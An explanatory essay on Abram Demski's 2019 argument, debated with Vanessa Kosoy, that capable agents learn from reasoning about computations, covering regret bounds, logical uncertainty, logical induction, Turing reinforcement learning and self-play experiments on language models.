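# Abram Demski's "Do Sufficiently Advanced Agents Use Logic?"

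## The question and the ideas it relies on

*Do Sufficiently Advanced Agents Use Logic?* is an essay that Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published on the AI Alignment Forum on 13 September 2019. Demski asks whether a capable learning agent would practise reasoning on computations and made-up cases as well as on what it observes, and whether a theory of rational agency has to account for this. The essay belongs to agent foundations, which seeks mathematical accounts of what it is to reason, decide and pursue goals well. Demski wrote it as one side of an argument with Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who approaches AI alignment through learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner is guaranteed to achieve with enough data or time.

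One of Demski's examples is an agent that has never played chess but has been told the rules. The rules define the legal moves and the winning positions, so they also determine which moves are best against perfect play in every position. The agent therefore has all the information it needs about the game, but it hasn't worked out what those moves are, and there are far too many positions to go through one by one. It could still play imaginary games against itself, notice that a queen brought out early gets chased around the board, and play reasonably well in its first real game. Demski thinks that once an agent understands the rules, its skill should be limited by how long it has had to think, not by how many games it has physically played.

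Chess programs that train against themselves already improve in this way, but because their programmers chose chess and built the practice games into the training. Demski wants the practice to come from the way the agent thinks about the world. One point of debate is the prediction that sufficiently capable agents will learn from the results of their own reasoning. Another is whether, if they do, a mathematical account of intelligence that omits this learning is missing something or only leaving out an implementation detail.

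In Demski's broad sense, an agent uses logic if it runs computations, sets itself puzzles or imagines situations, and then adjusts its ways of thinking based on the results. It does not have to be a theorem prover or store its beliefs as formulas.

### Rewards, models and regret

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the standard picture of an agent before criticising it. In this picture, an *agent* is whatever chooses the actions. A chess program, for example, is an agent whose actions are moves. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The *reward* is a number that the agent tries to make large, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. A *policy*, or strategy, is a rule that determines the next action from everything that has happened so far. An example of a bad policy in chess is "capture if you can, otherwise play the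 first legal move on the list".

A *hypothesis* is a candidate account of how the environment behaves. For example, "this opponent picks every move at random" gives a probability to each possible reply. An *incomplete model* describes some regularities and leaves the rest open. For example, "this opponent always accepts a sacrifice" is informative about only one kind of position. Kosoy gave a more exact example in August 2019, in the comments under Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). In each round of a repeated problem, a blackmail letter may arrive, the agent pays or refuses, and termites may infest its house at a cost *c*. Her incomplete model fixes the chance of termites at *p* whatever the agent does, but doesn't specify the probability of a letter. An agent can still use the model because, if it is true, refusing every demand keeps the expected loss to *pc*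 per round, however often letters arrive.

Learners also differ in what they learn. A *model-free* learner works from reward alone. In a game, it tries openings and keeps the ones that win. A *model-based* learner tries to predict the world and uses those predictions to choose its actions, so it would first study how its opponent tends to reply and then plan against those replies. The distinction matters because Demski begins his case for logic by asking why an agent that wants only reward should predict anything.

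Learning theorists usually judge a learner by its *regret*. Write $V_T(\pi)$ for the expected total reward over $T$ rounds when policy $\pi$ chooses the actions, and let $\Pi$ be a class of policies for comparison. Then

$$\text{Regret}_T \;=\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V_T(\pi) \;-\; V_T(\text{learner}).$$

Suppose the best of three fixed opening repertoires would have won 70 games out of 100 on average, and the learner wins 55 on average while finding out which one is best. Its regret is 15. A *regret bound* is a proof that regret cannot exceed some function of the number of games, $T$. If the bound is $2\sqrt{T}$, the learner may be as much as 20 wins behind after 100 games, or 0.2 per game. After 10,000 games it may be 200 behind, or 0.02 per game. The learner is said to learn in the sense that its average shortfall per game goes to zero as $T$ grows.

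A bound of this form gives almost no assurance about any particular game, including the first. It also has no term for thinking. $T$ counts rounds of interaction, so an agent that spent a year analysing openings starts at $T = 0$, just like one that was switched off all year. This explains why an agent that has never played is an awkward case for the theory. It doesn't show that regret is the wrong measure, since the analysis may well lower the agent's regret later.

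Bounds exist for prediction as well as for reward, and Demski and Garrabrant give the simplest one. Treat each hypothesis $h$ as an expert and give it a starting weight $w(h)$, its prior probability. A Bayesian forecaster who mixes the experts by weight gives the observed data $e$ a probability of at least $w(h)\,P(e \mid h)$, because that product is one of the terms in the mixture. Taking logarithms,

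$$-\log P(e) \;\le\; -\log P(e \mid h) \;+\; \log \frac{1}{w(h)}.$$

The left side is the forecaster's total loss, in the usual logarithmic scoring, and the first term on the right is the expert's. An expert with a starting weight of 1/1024 can therefore never get more than ten bits ahead of the forecaster, however long the data run. The proof does not assume that any expert is correct. But a guarantee about predicting well does not automatically extend to acting well. For AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeker, Demski and Garrabrant report that the existing optimality results need *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment has at least some probability in the agent's prior.

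### Uncertainty about what follows

The chess player knows the rules but not the best move. Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly what program the computer runs can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and they have not worked out the answer.

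Uncertainty about the coin is *empirical*, so someone has to look at the coin to resolve it. Uncertainty about the digit is *logical*. It concerns what follows from things already known, so thinking can reduce it without any new observation. Bayes' theorem works well for the coin, but the ordinary laws of probability don't allow any uncertainty about the digit. The argument for this takes three steps.

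1. If A implies B, then P(A) cannot exceed P(B), because B holds in every case in which A holds.
2. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that it is true. An "if… then" statement with a true second half is itself true, so "1+1=2" implies B. The same goes for every other truth of arithmetic. By the first step, P(1+1=2) cannot exceed P(B).
3. P(1+1=2) is 1. So P(B) is 1 as well.

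If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the negation of B, and P(B) is 0. Someone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly answer about one in ten, but that breaks the rules in both cases. The rules require the reasoner to already know every logical consequence of its beliefs, which is called *logical omniscience*.

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, makes the same point more generally. A coherent assignment of probabilities must give equivalent statements the same probability. Given the axioms of arithmetic, every provable statement is equivalent to a trivial truth, so it gets probability 1. A coherent reasoner can still be unsure about statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, but it can't be unsure about any digit of pi, because a long enough calculation determines each one.

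Mathematicians ignore the prohibition all the time, with good results. Yuan's example is a very large number *N*, which before any divisibility tests has a chance of about 1/ln *N* of being prime. For a number of around a hundred digits, that is roughly 1 in 230. The last digit shows that the number is odd, which doubles the chance. If the number is also not a multiple of 3, the chance rises by half, to about 1 in 77. Nothing here is random, and anyone who has the number written down already has all the data. Yet some degrees of belief are plainly better than others, and they change for good reasons as the work proceeds.

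Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. In 1967 Leonard Savage, whose axioms are one of the standard foundations for personal probability, raised it against his own theory. He remarked that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even when the computation would cost more than the bet could win. This adds to the three-step argument that logical omniscience, besides being out of reach, would often not be worth pursuing even where it is within reach, and a theory of rational behaviour ought to be able to recommend stopping. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, restate his challenge as how to represent uncertainty so that a person may learn just by thinking or computing. They suggest using a measure of how incoherent a person's odds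 are as a guide, instead of demanding perfect coherence.

An obvious repair is to require the inequality in the first step only once someone has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ian Hacking with an early version of this idea. The repair removes the contradiction but leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof, which is the only time anyone needs them. Logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues' method for assigning probabilities to statements that have not yet been proved or refuted, partly answers that question.

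### Agents inside the world

Demski resists treating logical omniscience as a harmless idealisation, for a reason that comes from the study of *embedded agency*, which concerns agents that are part of the physical world they act on. He and Scott Garrabrant explain it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and controller, and he can keep the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game would do in response to a given sequence of button presses. He does not have to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence, so she is smaller than it. A fully detailed model of that environment would have to include every detail of Emmy, including the model itself, so it will not fit in her head.

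AIXI is an extreme case of an agent like Alexei. It considers every computable environment, which requires it to be uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of those environments. Robots, people and computer programs are in Emmy's position.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that Emmy could be certain of the true physics and the exact initial conditions, which might fit on a page, and still be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. All her remaining uncertainty would then be logical. An agent smaller than its world normally has this kind of uncertainty, and better data does not remove it.

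Without omniscience, Emmy also has trouble with ordinary learning from experience. To test a hypothesis in the Bayesian way, she has to know what probability it assigns to what she has just seen. If she cannot derive that number, she cannot properly update on the evidence. This seems to me the better reply to the comparison with frictionless planes, because it shows that the method for handling observations, which had seemed unaffected, also stops working without omniscience.

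Kosoy accepts much of this diagnosis. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said the classical approach treats an agent as two channels, input and output, and leaves out the physical world. She described embedded agency as the attempt to fix that and connected it with the failure of realizability. She and Demski agree that real agents are bounded, but disagree about whether adding logic to the theory is the right way to account for that.

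### How the post came about

The essay continues a discussion between Demski and Kosoy on the MIRIx Discord server, an online group for people interested in MIRI's research, though Demski warns that his remarks don't summarize it. The two also had an overlapping public exchange on the forum, under a post by Finnveden. The post came from a writing day on 22 August, when everyone at the MIRI Summer Fellows Program had the whole day to write posts for the forum (Pace, 2019, *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*). Finnveden warned that settling on a philosophical position about a few toy decision problems is only the beginning, because no formal theory yet gives the right answer to all of them. Kosoy replied that the problem of making a decision can't be separated from the problem of learning the model behind it. Demski agreed and pressed her on which decision problems her approach could solve. Later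 in the thread he cited his own essay to explain that the agent he has in mind may never have met a given problem before and must find its strategy by reasoning about similar but smaller ones.

The essay has two parts. In the first, "Logic as Proxy", Demski responds to Kosoy's claim that hypotheses can be judged by predictive accuracy alone, so a theory of learning need not consider logic. He argues by analogy that practice at reasoning may help an agent act well, much as practice at prediction does. The second part, "Learning-Theoretic Criteria", is about how to tell whether an agent handles a decision problem well. Demski argues that theorists should assess the agent over a whole sequence of problems without revealing the sequence itself to the agent.

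Neither part contains a theorem, and Demski writes that he is not formulating a precise conjecture. He declines to present the question as learning theory against logic, and hopes for learning-theoretic results that support both learning from perception and learning from logic. He allows that the benefits he describes may turn out to be only a better prior over strategies.

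## Logic as a practice task: the argument and the objections

Demski first explains why prediction helps an agent that only wants reward, then argues that reasoning helps in the same way.

1. What an agent ultimately cares about is reward (task A), which may be hard to learn from directly.
2. Predicting observations (task B) is a very different activity. But the agent gets a lot of feedback on it, and hypotheses that predict well turn out to be useful for choosing actions.
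3. Reasoning about computations and imagined situations (task C) is related to reward in the same way. It is also a different activity, and it also provides useful information.
4. Sufficiently advanced agents will therefore probably practise task C.
5. A theory of rationality for agents with limited resources is missing something if it leaves out learning from prediction. For the same reason, it is missing something if it leaves out task C.

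In chess, task A is winning. Task B is guessing each of White's moves while watching a game. In a 40-move game, the guesser gets feedback 40 times, while a player gets one result. Task C is working through invented positions at home.

These steps bear on three claims. The *practice claim* is that capable agents will practise on computations. The *theory claim* is that a mathematical account of agency must describe this practice. The *formal-logic claim* is that the account must use formal logic, such as proofs from axioms. Each could be true without the next. Demski argues for the first two. He comes closest to the third when he says in the comments that he has to introduce logic from the start to discuss certain kinds of regret.

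### Why a reward-seeker should predict

Kosoy had said that predictive accuracy is enough to judge hypotheses. Demski asks why it should count at all, since an agent could judge its strategies by reward alone, as model-free learners do. His first answer is that a model-based agent can learn a great deal just by watching. But he notes that a model-free learner's strategies can also contain predictors. In chess, for example, one strategy is to tally how opponents answer each opening and prepare for the most common answer. A model-free learner would judge this strategy only by its wins. Demski therefore concedes that building in prediction may provide only "a better prior over strategies", and that the same may be true of logic.

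A better prior can still help. Under the earlier prediction bound, raising an expert's starting weight from 1/1024 to 1/4 cuts its greatest possible lead over the forecaster from ten bits to two. But the theorem takes the weights as given, so it can't explain why strategies that predict or practise deserve more weight. Demski thinks a theory of intelligence should be able to explain this, and that if the standard regret framework can't, that is a weakness. He thinks an agent needs predictions mainly while it has no effective strategy, and he doesn't want it to predict everything.

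Kosoy objects to the way Demski sets up the question. She says he thinks about what happens inside an algorithm, while she thinks about which guarantees it satisfies, because in her view people can only speculate about how intelligent agents work but should be able to explain what an intelligent agent is. The guarantee she usually looks for is a regret bound, which is stated in terms of reward rather than prediction. From Demski's reasoning, one would expect this to lead her to model-free algorithms, but she proves her bounds using *posterior sampling*, a model-based method. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then updates and draws again. She adopts this method because it lets her prove something about reward.

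Her more recent work has the same pattern. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner that chooses an option $x_t$ in each round, sees an outcome $y_t$ and receives a reward $r(x_t, y_t)$. Each hypothesis only partly specifies the outcomes, and an adversary chooses the rest. Regret is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big],$$

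where $V^*$ is the best expected reward per round that the true hypothesis guarantees against any adversary. Only reward counts in this formula. Yet the simplest algorithm in the paper keeps an estimate of the average outcomes each option could produce, and usually picks the option whose worst case looks best. That estimate is a predictive model, although an incomplete one. Kosoy and Pathak note that the learner doesn't need to learn about possibilities that the adversary never uses, which fits Demski's view that an agent need not predict everything.

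Demski accepted that Kosoy's methods don't fit his division between model-based and model-free learning, but he thought his analogy still held. If there is a formal connection between prediction and reward, there may be one between logic and reward too.

### Whether reasoning is like prediction

Kosoy doubts this step more than any other. She said there are natural models of how prediction helps an agent do well, but she knows of none for logic and would be very interested to be proved wrong. Prediction is obviously useful because an agent that can forecast the result of each action can choose the best one. Knowing the 87,653rd digit of pi is useless unless something the agent cares about depends on it. So practice on computations has to help in some other way, either because some of the computations matter in the environment or because the practice builds a general skill.

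Demski relies mostly on the second possibility. He imagines an agent making up maths puzzles to strengthen its reasoning. He wouldn't restrict it to computations that are certain to finish, because any restriction might exclude something instructive. He would also include imagined scenarios that are less well defined but closer to real life. Kosoy replied that the agent will never run any program for more than a short time. If the purpose of logic is to prove things about programs that take too long to run, she expects it to yield nothing tractable that a simpler approach couldn't. Demski answered that the agent would instead test ways of reasoning on programs it can run, where it can check the answers, and so get better at judging programs it can't run, some of which would matter in the outside world. Kosoy agreed that this idea has merit, but still saw no need to study it using formal logic.

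Demski expects agents to practise because capable agents sometimes do well the first time. If an agent acts effectively in a situation it has only watched, he assumes that some part of it has learned from perception, even if its overall design is model-free. If an agent quickly picks up a game like chess, he suspects that it has learned from hypothetical games. He admits that nobody can demand that a learning agent succeed on its first try, and says that the underlying issue is generalisation.

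Kosoy distrusts this kind of inference from behaviour to mechanism. She says an agent that makes up puzzles isn't necessarily a bad idea, but someone has to specify exactly what advantage the puzzles give it. She also rejects Demski's contrast between "learning-theoretic agents", which he says don't get things right on the first try, and agents that learn from logic. In her view, there are only agents with better or worse learning-theoretic properties. If a property is provably impossible in learning theory, an agent that uses logic can't have it either.

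The theory claim depends on what regret is supposed to measure. Demski thinks Kosoy works with a relatively fixed notion of regret and asks what helps achieve good bounds, while he is looking for a notion that captures something he wants to understand. He values logical induction, for example, because it helped him understand how mathematicians make conjectures, whether or not it improves any bound for a reward learner. Kosoy rejected this description, saying that she does both and that it is important to keep refining the regret criterion. They still disagree about what makes a new criterion worth having. Demski would accept one that explains a recognisable part of intelligence, whereas Kosoy wants to see how it connects to achieving goals.

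### Turing reinforcement learning

Kosoy then proposed a possible connection, *Turing reinforcement learning* (TRL), which she credited to the discussion with Demski and called "rather half-baked". In TRL, a reward learner is attached to a computer and can ask it to run any program for a limited time. The learner can also consider incomplete hypotheses that describe part of the environment in terms of a program, such as "this device behaves like program P". Unlike a standard learner, which has a fixed set of hypotheses, a TRL agent decides which programs to run and when.

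An example with invented numbers shows what the agent could gain. Every day at noon, the agent sees an eight-digit number and has ten seconds to press one of two buttons. The correct button earns 1 point and the other earns nothing. A 20-bit program, P1, always gives the correct button but takes an hour to run. Another program, P2, gives the same answers in one second but is 2,000 bits long. As a rule of thumb, identifying a program takes about as many yes-or-no observations as the program has bits, because each observation rules out about half of the remaining candidates. $H_1$ is the hypothesis that the correct buttons follow P1, $H_2$ is the hypothesis that they follow P2, and $M$ is the mathematical claim that the two programs agree.

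| What the agent learns | Noon rounds needed | Practice runs needed | Can it answer in ten seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H_1$ alone | 20 | 0 | No |
| $H_2$ directly | 2,000 | 0 | Yes |
| $H_1$ together with $M$ | 20 | 2,000 | Yes |

After 20 days the agent knows the rule but can't use it, because P1 finishes almost an hour too late. But the computer is idle for most of the day, so the agent can choose its own eight-digit numbers, run P1 on them and look for a faster program that gives the same answers. At one practice run an hour, it completes 2,000 runs in about 84 days. These runs replace 1,980 of the noon rounds, and from around day 104 the agent can use P2 and press the correct button every time. By day 2,000 it has about 1,950 points, compared with about 1,000 for an agent that guesses until it has learned $H_2$ from the noon rounds.

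These figures leave out the computation needed to find P2. There are about $2^{2000}$ programs of that length, far too many to try one by one, so a workable version would need a class of programs that the agent can search efficiently.

Kosoy's proposed guarantee covers any purely mathematical hypothesis $M$ combined with any hypothesis $H$ about the environment. The agent should learn to exploit the combination once it has enough mathematical samples for the complexity of $M$ and enough physical samples for the complexity of $H$. A hypothesis with lower prior probability is more complex in this sense and needs more samples. Unlike an ordinary regret bound, which depends only on the number of rounds of interaction, this guarantee also depends on the amount of practice. Kosoy thought it could plausibly be made rigorous but did not offer a proof.

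TRL supports the practice claim and explains why an agent would practise, since running programs in its free time later earns it reward. It also partly supports the theory claim, because the guarantee describes what practice contributes. But it does not support the formal-logic claim, because the agent learns that P1 and P2 agree by running them, without deriving anything from axioms. Kosoy would build into the prior that computations give consistent answers, and perhaps something about what programs mean. She doubted that a feasible algorithm could include anything as strong as proving theorems about programs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Demski agreed that TRL would capture some of his idea.

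Kosoy's later research agenda, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), keeps the proposal but calls such systems *metacognitive agents*. She dropped "reinforcement learning" from the name because it implies that the agent can learn its environment by trial and error, and she wanted to allow for *traps*, mistakes that the agent can't undo. If one of two doors leads permanently to a good outcome and the other to a bad one, and nothing indicates which is which, no learner can guarantee low regret in both possible worlds. Running a program is usually harmless, however, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations. This is a further reason to practise, since the agent can recover from mistakes in its computations that it couldn't recover from in the world.

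Kosoy describes this framework as closely related to MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, though she thinks logical induction is not enough, partly because it guarantees good beliefs but not success in achieving goals. One of her suggested starting points is also relevant to the search problem in the button example. Algorithms already exist for identifying an unknown *automaton*, a simple machine with a limited number of internal states. They can run the machine on inputs of their choice, and they receive a counterexample to each wrong description they propose. The number of queries they need is polynomial in the number of states. In 2023 her proposals were still a list of research directions.

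Kosoy has since argued that guarantees for metacognitive agents don't easily reduce to ordinary regret bounds. A standard is too weak if it ignores what an agent could learn by running programs, and usually impossible to meet if it is set by an agent that already knows every program's output. The useful standard lies between the two and has to refer to computations explicitly, which is close to Demski's theory claim.

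### Models that set themselves problems

The practice claim is a prediction about learning systems, so experiments can test parts of it. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on coding problems that the models wrote themselves. The model has to work out a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program from examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter checks the answers. When the model solves a problem in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, it receives a reward of $1 - s$ for having proposed it, or nothing if $s$ is 0 or 1. For example, a problem that it solves once in eight tries earns 7/8.

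The training included no mathematics problems, but the models got better at mathematics. Across six benchmarks, a general 7-billion-parameter model improved by 10.9 percentage points on average, and a version specialised in code improved by 15.2 points, from 23.9 to 39.1. Models that other groups had trained on human-selected coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. Larger models benefited more. The average gain across coding and mathematics was 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. These results support Demski's premise that practice on computations carries over to other tasks.

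The improvement may still be a "better prior" of the kind Demski worried about. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) compared the self-trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models with the original models, measuring how often at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. The self-trained models did better when *k* was small and the original models did better when *k* was large, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that the training makes good answers more likely but can't produce solutions outside the original model's range.

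A later experiment, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), removes the original model and starts with two randomly initialised networks. One writes programs, and the other learns to predict the bytes those programs output. The program-writer gets more reward when the predictor can learn from the output by building on what the predictor has recently learned. Cowsik and colleagues had first considered rewarding difficulty alone, but a program can make its output hard to predict just by adding random bytes.

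They then tested the predictor on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. Neither network had trained on any natural data, although the researchers used text and DNA to choose training settings. Prediction improved steadily with more computation. It improved much more slowly when the programs came from a fixed random distribution, so the choice of practice problems mattered. In Demski's terms, practice at task C improved performance at task B. The networks were small, with fewer than 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues also point out that facts about a particular world still have to come from interacting with it. This kind of practice can better prepare an agent to learn the rules of chess, but it can't teach the agent those rules.

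In both experiments, the designers built the practice loop of setting and solving problems and chose its rewards. The results therefore show that such practice can help, but not that an agent would start it on its own.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, come closer to testing that. They gave five language models a text version of a game with six potions, each with a hidden recipe, and compared the models' choices with those of 175 people who had played the game in an earlier study. Players chose which potion to attempt in each of 144 free rounds, then took a surprise test on all the recipes. People tended to learn the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in cycles. They succeeded in 40% of the free rounds and 64% of the test rounds on those potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people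 in the free rounds but dropped sharply in the test, because they had kept repeating recipes that already worked. Prompting them to reason step by step reduced the drop somewhat. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cycled through the potions without being told to and scored almost perfectly on the test. But it practised in the game itself, with feedback on every attempt, so this is only indirect evidence that a model would practise on computations of its own.

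## Logical induction and the reasons for studying logic

Demski's claim about theory would be easier to assess if there were a mathematical account of learning from reasoning. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is the best-developed candidate. Its reasoner never has to act in the world and gets feedback from a program that prints theorems. Demski and Kosoy both learned from it, though they disagree about which part was valuable.

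### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction treats beliefs as prices. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. When the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 30%, anyone may buy or sell its shares for 30 cents.

1. A *deductive process* prints theorems. By day $n$ it has produced a finite set $D_n$, which contains everything from earlier days.
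2. A *market* gives every sentence $\phi$ a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 on each day.
3. A *trader* is a program that reads the day's prices and places orders. It must work out its orders for day $n$ in a time that is polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$ steps, so it can't simply calculate every answer.

Let $H_n$ be the cash and shares that a trader holds on day $n$, and let $W(H_n)$ be their value if $W$ is the correct assignment of true and false to sentences. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

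$$\{\,W(H_n) : n \ge 1,\; W \text{ consistent with } D_n\,\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader can make unlimited profit while never risking more than some fixed loss. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose that no fast method predicts distant digits of pi, and that on day $n$ the price of "the $n$th digit of pi is a 7" is always 30 cents. A trader that sells one share collects 30 cents and has to pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 20 cents. Each unsettled sale could still lose 70 cents, so if the trader sold a share every day while the deductive process fell further behind, its possible loss would have no limit. It instead keeps at most ten sales open and waits for the digits to come in. Its profit still grows forever, which the criterion forbids. At a steady price of 4 cents,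 a buyer would gain an average of 6 cents a share in the same way. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market of this kind exists for every deductive process. For any one trader, they can find prices at which it places no orders, because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, and an order that changes from buying to selling has to pass through zero. They combine the traders into a single "supertrader", which takes more of them into account each day, and set each day's prices so that the supertrader places no orders.

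### What the criterion guarantees

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) sketches the main proofs, most of which describe a trader that would get rich if the result were false. For example, if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Logical induction rules out such a trader, so every price converges. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the ordinary laws of probability and give every theorem probability 1.

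The result that matters most for Demski's argument is about the time before the limit. Take a program that quickly writes down one true statement a day, $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$, each of which is provable but may take the deductive process an enormous time to reach. Then

$$P_n(\phi_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty .$$

If the prices stayed well below $1, a trader could profit by buying each statement on its day and waiting for the proof. The prices therefore come to reflect the pattern long before the individual cases can be checked. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who would begin to believe Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

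The market can also price sentences about its own prices, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 80 cents". A low price would make the sentence true and a high price would make it false, so either would be a mistake. Over a series of such sentences, the price approaches 80 cents.

All these guarantees are asymptotic, so the theory doesn't show whether the price in the pi example will be near 10 cents by day 1,000 or only by day one trillion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it wastes computation, converges with poor bounds and doesn't decide what is worth thinking about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs. Demski's chess player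 therefore can't use it to work out how long to practise.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows why a program can reach full coherence only in the limit. Fully coherent probabilities over the sentences of arithmetic give every theorem a 1 and add up correctly for incompatible sentences. The paper proves that some of these assignments are *limit computable*, meaning that a program can print a series of guesses that converges to the right probability. But none is computable in the usual sense, in which a program delivers the answer to any accuracy requested. A program that could do so to within a third would separate all the provable sentences from all the refutable ones, which is impossible by a classic theorem of logic.

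Logical induction fits this result. Each day's price $P_n(\phi)$ is computable, and the prices over successive days are the series of guesses. Since their limit is coherent, it can't be computable. Mercier and colleagues see little value in limit computability, because nobody can tell at any finite stage how far off the guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Their complaint is fair for the price of a single sentence. The theorem about patterns is more useful because it covers prices on the day they are needed, although it too gives no date by which they will be good.

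Mercier and colleagues also examine a stronger condition, under which the probability of a general claim must be the limit of the probability that its first $n$ cases all hold. This forces every truth of arithmetic to have probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0, and no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment. Garrabrant and colleagues left out a closely related condition, noting that no computable method could meet it and stay coherent in the limit.

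### Partial models with or without logic

Logical induction gave Demski a way to think about partial models, as well as an account of conjecture. He had previously thought in terms of Bayesian reasoners, whose hypotheses assign a probability to every possible observation. A trader in logical induction, however, can bet on a few sentences and ignore the rest. For example, Kosoy's termite hypothesis could be a trader that bets whenever the price of "termites this round" differs from $p$ and never bets on whether a blackmail letter will arrive.

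Kosoy said that logical induction had also helped move her away from "Bayesian purism" and towards incomplete models, but she didn't think logic was the important part. She wasn't sure the forecasting method was important either, though she allowed that it might matter somehow. A market combines its traders into one price for each sentence, including sentences about letters. A reward learner doesn't need these prices if it uses *maximin*, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case under the model. In the termite problem, that policy is to refuse every demand.

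The pi example supports Kosoy, since it uses no axioms, only something that eventually reveals the digits. Logic is more useful when claims constrain each other. For example, a program can't output both 0 and 1 on the same input, and a logical inductor learns to price those two claims at no more than about $1 in total before it can run the program. Logic also covers claims that no finite run can confirm, such as "this program never halts". Kosoy's TRL agent learns only from programs it can run for a short time, so whether it loses anything by leaving out formal logic depends on how often such claims affect its rewards.

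Demski agreed that logical induction is infeasible. People estimate the plausibility of arithmetical statements without doing anything like it, so in his view the theory describes what it means to do this well but doesn't explain how people do it.

### Why MIRI worked with logic

MIRI had faced similar doubts before. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave it $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. For that decision, twelve anonymous reviewers assessed three MIRI papers. Two were about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. The third was about proof systems that reason about themselves.

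Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that practical advanced AI "will almost certainly not be logic-based". But he expected any general AI to face problems whose consequences it could not fully work out, and he wanted a theory of how to reason in that position. He saw logic as the simplest formal setting for such a theory. Mathematicians already had a precise language for claims such as "this program outputs 7" and a large body of theory about them, and Soares said that MIRI would happily switch to better tools. This is a reason to use logic in toy models, but it doesn't imply the formal-logic claim, that a finished account of agency must contain proofs and axioms.

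In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) gives an example of the kind of problem Soares had in mind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. If the opponent is unfamiliar and time is limited, FairBot may find no proof, and it then has no way to represent that cooperation is likely. Levine presents logical induction as one answer, because it can assign a probability to "this opponent cooperates" while the search for a proof continues.

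#### The objection about heuristics

One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) thought the problem studied in the paper on proof systems would probably never arise. The reviewer expected agents to be "heuristic reasoners", which use logic when it helps but don't fundamentally work by proving theorems. Soares replied that if heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. He added that the paradoxes of self-reference are not specific to systems built on logic.

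The 80-cent sentence illustrates his point. Someone whose friend can read their beliefs with a brain scanner faces the same difficulty with the claim "you will give this claim a probability below 80%", even if they have never studied logic. The reply is weaker when the difficulty comes from demanding proof. Another reviewer thought that reasoners who judge their own reliability on ordinary evidence, as people do, would probably avoid the problem in that paper. Soares largely agreed, noting that people manage to trust themselves most of the time.

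Recent work has applied limited traders to systems that are plainly heuristic. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, treats a language model's stated probabilities as prices and looks for small sets of bets that make a profit whatever the truth is. If a model gives 70% to a claim and 60% to its negation, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.30 and will owe $1. The profit is 30 cents, or 15 cents per share, which is also the largest guaranteed profit per share that Dragonevskiy found across models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training against such traders cut the profit from negations about a hundredfold.

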